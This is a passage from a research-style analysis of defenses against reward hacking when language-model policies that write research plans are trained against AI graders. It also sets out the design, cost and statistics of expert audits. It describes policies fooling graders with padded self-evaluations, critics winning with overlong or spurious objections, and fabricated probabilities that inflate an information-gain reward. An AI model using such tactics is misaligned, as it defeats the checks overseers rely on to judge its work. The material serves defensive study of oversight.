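Developers can also add criteria that penalize padding and errors. Mahmoud and colleagues credit He and colleagues with proposing such criteria after seeing policies write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. Giving existing penalties more weight might achieve little. Given the number of criteria of each kind satisfied before and after Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, the total reward would have risen unless absence-based criteria carried more than 88% of the weight. A different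 weighting might have changed what the policy learned, but the existing penalties captured little of the decline in factual correctness. For plans, it would be better to penalize any design whose main comparison would come out the same under both hypotheses, because "avoid weak designs" would probably be too vague.

### Several graders, or a grader and a critic

An ensemble combines the scores of several graders, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest, so the policy has to exploit errors in more than one. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles of reward models help reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

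Shared errors limit what an ensemble can do. If each of m graders has errors with variance v, and any two graders' errors have a correlation of c, the error in their average score has variance

v × (c + (1 − c) ÷ m).

With c = 0.6, averaging five graders leaves 68% of the variance, and even an unlimited number would leave 60%. Language models may well share the tendency to overlook a missing control. Graders that use the same rubric also share its omissions. Running extra graders also takes more compute, whereas Rubric Dropout requires no additional grading.

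Debate gives a single grader more help by adding a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one policy to write both solutions to mathematics problems and critiques arguing that those solutions were wrong. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

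| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the grader alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, because developers without an answer key can't tell which checkpoint is best. With the grader alone, accuracy fell as the reward kept rising. When the researchers weakened the grader further, letting the solver reply a second time compensated.

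The critic can exploit the grader as well. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the grader favored long text. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room for a careful explanation. Kenton and colleagues report that debate also improved accuracy in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, but that the critic in that experiment learned to win with spurious objections.

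A critic could point out that none of a plan's possible results would distinguish between two explanations, a flaw the grader may find easier to check than to notice unprompted. If the grader can consider objections beyond the rubric, debate might also make up for missing criteria. But unlike a mathematics answer, which is right or wrong, almost any plan could include another ablation or a larger sample. A critic rewarded for lowering the grade would have an incentive to demand such additions even if they wouldn't make the study more informative. The policy might then learn to include them in advance, making plans less feasible.

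### Rewarding stated predictions

A developer could try to reward informativeness directly. Each plan would state how likely each result is under each hypothesis, and the reward would be the expected information gain computed from those numbers. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a related reward, Bayesian surprise, in automated discovery. It depends on how far an experiment's results shift a language model's belief, so it requires running the experiment first.

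If the policy supplies the probabilities, it can easily invent them. For the earlier plan with no equal-training control, the true chances of a positive result under the two hypotheses were 90% and 85%, so the reward was about 0.004 bits. If the policy claimed 99% and 1% instead, its reward would rise to 0.92 bits without any change to the study.

Running some of the studies and penalizing inaccurate forecasts would only partly help. If both hypotheses are equally likely, this plan gives a positive result 87.5% of the time. The false probabilities imply a rate of 50%, so the results would expose them over many studies. But the policy could instead report a 100% chance of a positive result if the method works and a 75% chance if it doesn't. These also average to 87.5%, so the forecast would be perfectly calibrated, yet the claimed information gain would be 0.14 bits, over 30 times the true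 value.

The policy could gain still more if it also chose the prior. It could claim that the method has an 87.5% chance of working, and that the study will be positive if and only if the method works. The forecast would again be 87.5%, but the claimed gain would be 0.54 bits. To catch these false claims, someone would need to know how likely a positive result is under each hypothesis, for example by running the study on simulated cases where the answer is known.

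Bayesian surprise has a similar weakness if the policy reports its own beliefs. A shift from 50% to 95% counts as about 0.7 bits, while a shift from 5% to 95% counts as about 3.8 bits, so the policy would benefit from claiming to doubt results it expects. A separate model could supply the beliefs, but when it has only a plan to read, its estimate of the shift is another grade based on the text.

### When the check is another language model

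The defenses address different failures, and most of the evidence for them comes from language models.

| Defense | Main failure it addresses | Text in the tests | Basis of the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-internalization gap (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Grader error | Medical and scientific answers | Three language models with the same rubrics |
| Random removal of criteria (Yang, Guo and colleagues) | Grader error | Medical and scientific answers | One stronger language model |
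| New criteria during training (Shao and colleagues) | Missing criteria | Research reports | Benchmark rubrics that people wrote or checked |
| Changes to the whole reward system (Li, Chen and colleagues) | Both | Writing and roleplay | Three language models |
| Comparison of strong answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Missing criteria | General, health and finance questions | GPT-4.1, plus benchmarks with expert rubrics |
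| Attack and repair (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) | Missing criteria | Answers to general requests | Known preferences and GPT-4.1 |
| Debate (Kenton and colleagues) | Grader error | Mathematics | Correct answers |

Of the training results in this table, only those for debate use an answer key. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a biased held-out grader can still reveal hacking, because a constant bias would shift all its scores equally and couldn't make them fall while the training grader's scores rise. They acknowledge that this reasoning fails if the held-out grader's errors change as the policy changes.

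The comparison can also reveal overoptimization but can't rule it out, because graders with the same blind spot can agree throughout training. Developers could easily check whether the held-out grader notices missing controls by deleting the sentence that describes the decisive control from a sound plan and having the grader score both versions. If the grades are the same, developers can't use that grader's scores to tell whether training is removing such controls.

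## Held-out expert audits: design, cost and limits

Goel and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable models, who have no stronger language model to check plans, would need human experts to decide when to stop training. Their own 225-hour expert study covered only one trained checkpoint. To detect overoptimization, experts would have to compare an earlier trained checkpoint with a later one, and nobody seems to have published such a study of research plans. All the calculations below, including sample sizes, therefore rely on standard formulas and assumed rates.

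### Running an audit

Before training starts, the developer should decide which checkpoints to compare, how many plans experts will judge, and what result would require going back to an earlier checkpoint. Without a fixed rule, the developer may look at the verdicts as they arrive and stop once the difference seems large enough. Testing five times at equal intervals, each time at the usual 5% level, raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

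Next, someone outside the training team draws research goals at random from a set the policy never trained on, and each checkpoint writes a plan for every goal. If people will only read plans picked by best-of-n selection, experts should audit those. In the earlier example, the grader badly misread one plan in 500. Experts would need to read 1,151 unselected plans for a 90% chance of seeing one of these. If they read two plans, each the grader's top pick from 1,000, the chance would be 98%.

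The experts should not know a plan's grade or which checkpoint wrote it, and the order within each pair should be random. Complete blinding is difficult. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, had four physicists review 32 one-page plans for eight projects. For each project, a human researcher had written one plan and language models had written three. All the plans used the same template, and a model had corrected the grammar in the human ones. The reviewers still recognized 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, often because an AI plan looked "too clean" or gave its timeline in round numbers. Experts in an audit could similarly come to associate superfluous detail with later checkpoints. Asking them at the end to guess which plan came later would show how well the blinding worked.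 (The physicists guessed before they scored each plan, which may have influenced their scores.)

The questions should make experts think about results before they form an overall opinion. For each plan, experts could name the main rival explanations, list the results the study might produce, and write down what they would believe after each one. They could also estimate how likely each result is under each explanation. Given a prior, these estimates are enough to calculate the expected information gain. For the earlier plan with no equal-training control, an expert who thought of longer training as a rival explanation would have to write nearly the same probability of an improvement under both explanations. After answering these questions for both plans, the expert would choose which study they would rather see carried out.

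### Why the verdicts must stay out of the reward

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 plans are hollow, meaning they look rigorous but their results would settle almost nothing. Experts recognize 30 of these and always miss the other 20. If the developer adds the experts' verdicts to the reward, the policy may learn to stop writing plans like the 30. The next audit would then find no hollow plans, even though about 2% of plans would still be hollow. The policy might also write more plans like the 20 if whatever hides their flaws also earns high grades, and the audits would keep finding nothing. Bowkis and colleagues expect this effect from training on human approval.

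Experts' verdicts can influence training even if they never enter the reward. A developer might read the experts' comments, add criteria to the rubric, train again, and ask the same experts for a new audit. The comments could well improve the plans, but the new audit would no longer be an independent check, because the developer has fixed only what these experts notice. A better design would have one panel help with the rubric and another do the audit. This only partly solves the problem, since experts with similar backgrounds may overlook the same things.

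### Comparing two checkpoints

If two checkpoints write equally good plans, experts should prefer the later one's plan in half of all comparisons. Suppose the later plans have become worse and experts prefer them only 40% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent comparisons must be

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)]² ≈ 194.

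If each comparison takes the 45 minutes that Goel and colleagues allowed, the comparisons take about 146 hours in total. At the rate Si and colleagues paid their reviewers, $50 for a review that took 52.5 minutes on average, the work would cost about $8,300. Both figures depend heavily on the size of the decline.

| How often experts prefer the later plan | Comparisons needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
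| 30% | 47 | 35 |
| 40% | 194 | 146 |
| 45% | 783 | 587 |

An audit with 100 comparisons would detect the 40% case only about half the time, so finding no significant difference would give the developer little reassurance.

Experts' mistakes move the preference rate toward 50%. Suppose the later plan is better in only 30% of pairs, and experts identify the better plan 75% of the time. They will prefer the later plan in 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 40% of comparisons. Detecting the decline then takes 194 comparisons, instead of the 47 needed with perfect experts. If experts did no better than guessing, no number of comparisons would be enough. In a small test by Wen, Si and colleagues, experts did no better than guessing, although they spent far less than 45 minutes on each pair.

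The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If three experts judge each pair of plans and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.2, the audit needs 1.4 times as many judgments, or about 272. Having one expert judge each pair and using more goals is therefore a more efficient way to estimate an average over many plans. In their instructions to annotators, Goel and colleagues planned for 500 goals with three experts each, which would have taken 1,125 hours, but their published study covers 100 goals.

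### Finding rare hollow plans

Comparing averages can miss a serious problem that affects few plans. If 5% of plans are hollow and experts recognize every one, the chance of catching at least one among n plans is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 90% at n = 45. If experts recognize only 60% of hollow plans, the chance of catching one falls to 3% per plan, and the audit needs 76 plans for the same 90% chance. At 45 minutes per plan, the time required rises from 34 hours to 57.

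An audit that finds no hollow plans does not rule them out. If experts read 45 plans and find none hollow, the true share could still be as high as 6.4% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), or 10.7% if they recognize only 60% of hollow plans. If one plan in 1,000 is hollow, even experts who recognize every hollow plan need to read 2,302 plans for a 90% chance of finding one.

Experts will also flag some good plans. Suppose they flag 60% of hollow plans and 10% of the others. If 5% of plans are hollow, experts will flag 12.5% of all plans, and only 24% of those flagged will be hollow. A second expert should therefore check each flagged plan, which adds about ten checks to an audit of 76 plans.

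### What happens when developers reuse an audit

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints that all write plans exactly as good as the untrained model's. Experts compare each checkpoint with the untrained model 100 times, so each win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking checkpoint will therefore win about 59% of its comparisons, although its true win rate is 50%. At least one checkpoint will also seem significantly better than the untrained model about 40% of the time.

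The inflation is smaller if the errors are correlated, as they probably would be if the same experts judged every checkpoint on the same goals. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls from about 9 points to about 6.6.

The simplest remedy is to choose a checkpoint using one set of comparisons, then test it with new goals and new experts and report only the second result. The second win rate would average 50% in this example, because luck in the first round has no effect on it. But if the developer dislikes the result and resumes training, the next checkpoint needs another fresh sample of goals and experts.

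In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied the same problem in ordinary machine learning, where researchers reserve a set of data, called a holdout, for checking. They list checking whether to stop training as one form of reuse. In a simulation with random labels, where no model can be more than 50% accurate, they used a holdout of 10,000 examples to help choose a model's variables. The model then appeared to be over 63% accurate on the same holdout.

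Their solution, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what a researcher can learn from the holdout. For each question, such as how accurate a model is, it compares the answers from the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, the researcher gets the training answer and learns only that the holdout answer is similar. If they are far apart, the researcher gets the holdout answer with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the researcher can no longer use the holdout. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

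For plans, a held-out language model could supply the first answer, because the guarantee that Dwork and colleagues prove doesn't depend on where that answer comes from. Developers would then learn the experts' win rate only when it differed clearly from the model's. But the guarantee requires far more data than experts could provide. Under the formula, answering 20 questions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement, would require a holdout of about 1.1 million goals. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings in their proof for direct use, and their simulation used less demanding ones, but even 10,000 comparisons would take experts 7,500 hours per checkpoint. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also criticizes the method because it can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses. A policy that is overoptimizing its training grader would produce many disagreements,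 which could use up the budget.

A simpler result from the same work is more practical for audits. After researchers have received k yes-or-no answers from a holdout, the next check is at most 2ᵏ times as likely to mislead them as it would be with fresh data. Suppose a checkpoint passes an audit when experts significantly prefer its plans to the untrained model's. After three pass-or-fail verdicts based on the same goals and experts, a fourth checkpoint could be up to eight times as likely to pass wrongly than with fresh goals and experts. The developer can compensate by dividing the 5% significance level by eight, which raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a 60% preference from 194 to about 317. Exact win rates and comments have many more possible values than pass-or-fail verdicts, so showing them to the developer would require a much larger correction.

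### Experts who respond to signs of rigor

A fresh sample and careful blinding don't help if experts overrate the same features as the training grader. Goel and colleagues told their experts to reject a rubric criterion if the relevant part of the plan had any weakness, but the experts generally accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. They judged that the untrained model's plans satisfied 73.8% of the criteria and the trained model's 79.8%. When Claude-4-Sonnet graded the full test set, the figures were 23.2% and 30.2%. Mahmoud and colleagues found that language-model graders' most common mistake was also to give credit for an incomplete treatment. Experts can be lenient with any plan, so this problem can arise even if training doesn't teach models to mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues presented evidence that it does, but that evidence is disputed.

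Leniency matters less when experts compare two plans than when they score one, if they are equally lenient with both. But leniency would hide overoptimization if later plans covered more topics and experts gave them credit for the extra coverage.

There is good evidence that language models miss decisive flaws in research plans, but how often experts miss them is unknown. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one planted flaw. A typical plan was about 1,050 words long, and a typical edit changed about 20 of them. On a test set that left out the easiest pairs, the strongest models chose the original in both presentation orders only about 78–79% of the time. When they chose wrongly, they sometimes treated added detail as rigor. One model judged a leak of information into the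 experiment acceptable because the plan disclosed it.

The study also used human experts, but only to check the test itself. The experts knew that every pair contained a flawed plan and saw the differences highlighted. Most people who audit plans would have neither advantage.

Developers could measure experts' recognition rate by mixing flawed plans of this kind into an audit. If experts caught 24 of 40 planted flaws, their recognition rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 75%. The developer could then estimate

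share of hollow plans = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recognition rate − false-alarm rate).

In the earlier example, this gives (12.5% − 10%) ÷ (60% − 10%) = 5%, the correct share. The estimate will be too low if the hollow plans that training produces are harder to recognize than the planted ones. This is quite likely because training favors flaws that at least one grader has already missed.

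An expert who uses a language model to judge the plans would also bring the model's biases into the audit. Goel and colleagues caught someone doing this in their pilot, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference were fully AI-generated. In Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues' study, the human reviewers gave human and AI plans almost the same average score (3.52 and about 3.5 out of 5), while two language models scored the AI plans about 0.9 points higher. Both plans in an audit would come from AI, so a preference for AI plans might cancel out, but a preference for the style of later checkpoints would still bias the comparison.

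### Asking for the fatal flaw

Experts could look for a plan's most serious flaw instead of giving it a score. Ebadian and colleagues found that models often noticed a planted flaw but gave it too little weight, for example by dismissing it as standard practice. On 896 of the harder pairs of plans, two models did better when told that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when also told the type of flaw, such as a comparison that changes two things at once. Writing separate reviews that sorted problems by severity also helped, even without any hint of a planted flaw.

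These results come from language models, but people may have similar difficulties. Si and colleagues' reviewers rarely discussed missing baselines until they saw the finished experiments. An audit could include the question, "If every step of this study goes well, what is the strongest reason it might still fail to answer its question?" The expert would also have to name a result that both the study's hypothesis and a rival explanation could produce, which makes the objection easier to check than a score of 6 out of 10. In the earlier example, the rival explanation would be longer training, and the ambiguous result would be an improved benchmark score.

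Scoring plans separately may also be less accurate than comparing them directly. Language models favored the original plan less often when they scored each plan separately than when they compared the two, by 4 to 19 percentage points depending on the model. If experts have the same difficulty, they should compare plans in pairs to detect a change between checkpoints. But a tie can hide a flaw that both plans share, such as a missing decisive control, so experts should also check each plan for fatal flaws.

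The disadvantage is that people told to find a flaw will usually find one. Experts who reviewed 210 pairs for Ebadian and colleagues rejected 44 as invalid or ambiguous. In most of these cases, they agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the study clearly worse. The sample deliberately included many difficult pairs, so the rate of disagreement across all pairs would be lower. Even so, a developer should not count an objection as fatal until a second expert, who doesn't know which checkpoint wrote the plan, agrees that it is.

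Clear definitions of serious defects may help experts agree. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts reviewed 280 outputs from AI-assisted social science projects without knowing which version of the system had produced them. They looked for critical defects in feasibility, consistency, and whether the design could identify the effect it claimed to measure. Their average pairwise Cohen's κ was 0.67, much higher than the agreement usually found among grant reviewers, though different measures of agreement aren't directly comparable. The experts judged research outputs rather than plans alone, which probably made some defects easier to see.

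### Records and results

Reviewers of finished research can examine code, data and logs as well as the text. According to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), Luo and colleagues found that audits of AI research were 53.7% accurate with the manuscript alone and 81.5% accurate with records of how the AI had done the work. The set was split evenly between sound and flawed research, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) similarly notes that AI reviewers cannot detect invented ablations if they see only the paper. *FARS* (2026) therefore combines expert reviews of AI-written papers with an integrity check against each paper's underlying files.

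A plan has no such records. An expert can in principle find a design flaw by reading the plan, so the lack of records matters more when the team promises something it can't do or includes a control that won't work. Someone has to do at least some of the study to check for those problems.

Participants in Si and colleagues' study spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, as long as 137 text comparisons would take. In an audit by execution, researchers would carry out a sample of plans without knowing which checkpoint wrote each one, and reviewers would judge what people could conclude from the results, including negative ones. The sample must be random, rather than the experts' favorites, because the developer also needs to learn what happens to plans that experts underrate.

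| Audit | Hours | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 text comparisons | 146 | Can detect a moderate change in experts' preferences | Depends on what experts notice in the text |
| 76 plans checked for fatal flaws | 57, plus second checks | Likely to find a problem in 5% of plans | Experts may dispute which flaws are fatal |
| 10 plans carried out | 1,030 | Shows whether the plans work in practice | Likely to miss rare problems |
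| 12 pairs of plans carried out | 2,472 | Compares two checkpoints by their results | Detects only large differences |

If 30% of plans are hollow, carrying out ten gives a 97% chance of including at least one hollow plan, but the chance falls to 40% if only 5% are hollow. With 12 pairs, the earlier checkpoint's study would have to be better in at least 10 for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if the earlier checkpoint were better in 80% of all pairs, it would reach 10 of 12 only about 56% of the time.

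The developer would also need to recruit more people than the number of plans suggests. Si and colleagues recruited 66 participants, and 43 finished. Nearly all the others left for personal reasons, but one project ended because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent parts of the method. The researchers excluded that project, which was reasonable because they wanted to measure the original ideas. In an audit, a plan too vague to carry out should count as a failure, because leaving it out would make the policy look better than it is.

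The two kinds of audit work well together. Experts could judge a large sample of plans from the text, and researchers could then carry out a few chosen at random from that sample. If studies that the experts had praised often turned out to be uninformative, the developer would know to trust the text audit less. Five or ten completed studies would reveal gross errors in the experts' judgment but would be too few to measure its accuracy precisely.

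### Whether experts can keep up

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that human review can reliably catch errors in AI-generated alignment research. Keeping expert verdicts out of the reward addresses only part of their argument, because they also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so don't look for. In their example, a research agent testing whether a model is scheming names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model. An expert reading the plan for such a test may not think to ask about file names.

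A random audit does not need many more comparisons as the amount of AI research grows, because a sample of 194 measures experts' average preference about as precisely for a million plans as for 55,000. But Bowkis and colleagues are also concerned about errors that many studies share, since agents with the same training may make the same assumptions. Experts who read plans one at a time could accept fifty studies that all depend on one faulty benchmark. To find such errors, some experts would need to read groups of plans together and look for shared assumptions.

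Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields, later experiments reveal many of the errors that reviewers miss. Researchers can use the same kind of correction for most machine-learning studies by carrying out a random sample of plans. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research on whether a very capable AI system is safe to deploy, where finding an error only after deployment could be catastrophic. Researchers can still carry out plans for such work on weaker models, but someone then has to judge whether the results apply to the stronger one. Bowkis and colleagues expect some arguments of this kind to become too complex for people to evaluate, and auditing more plans would not solve that problem.
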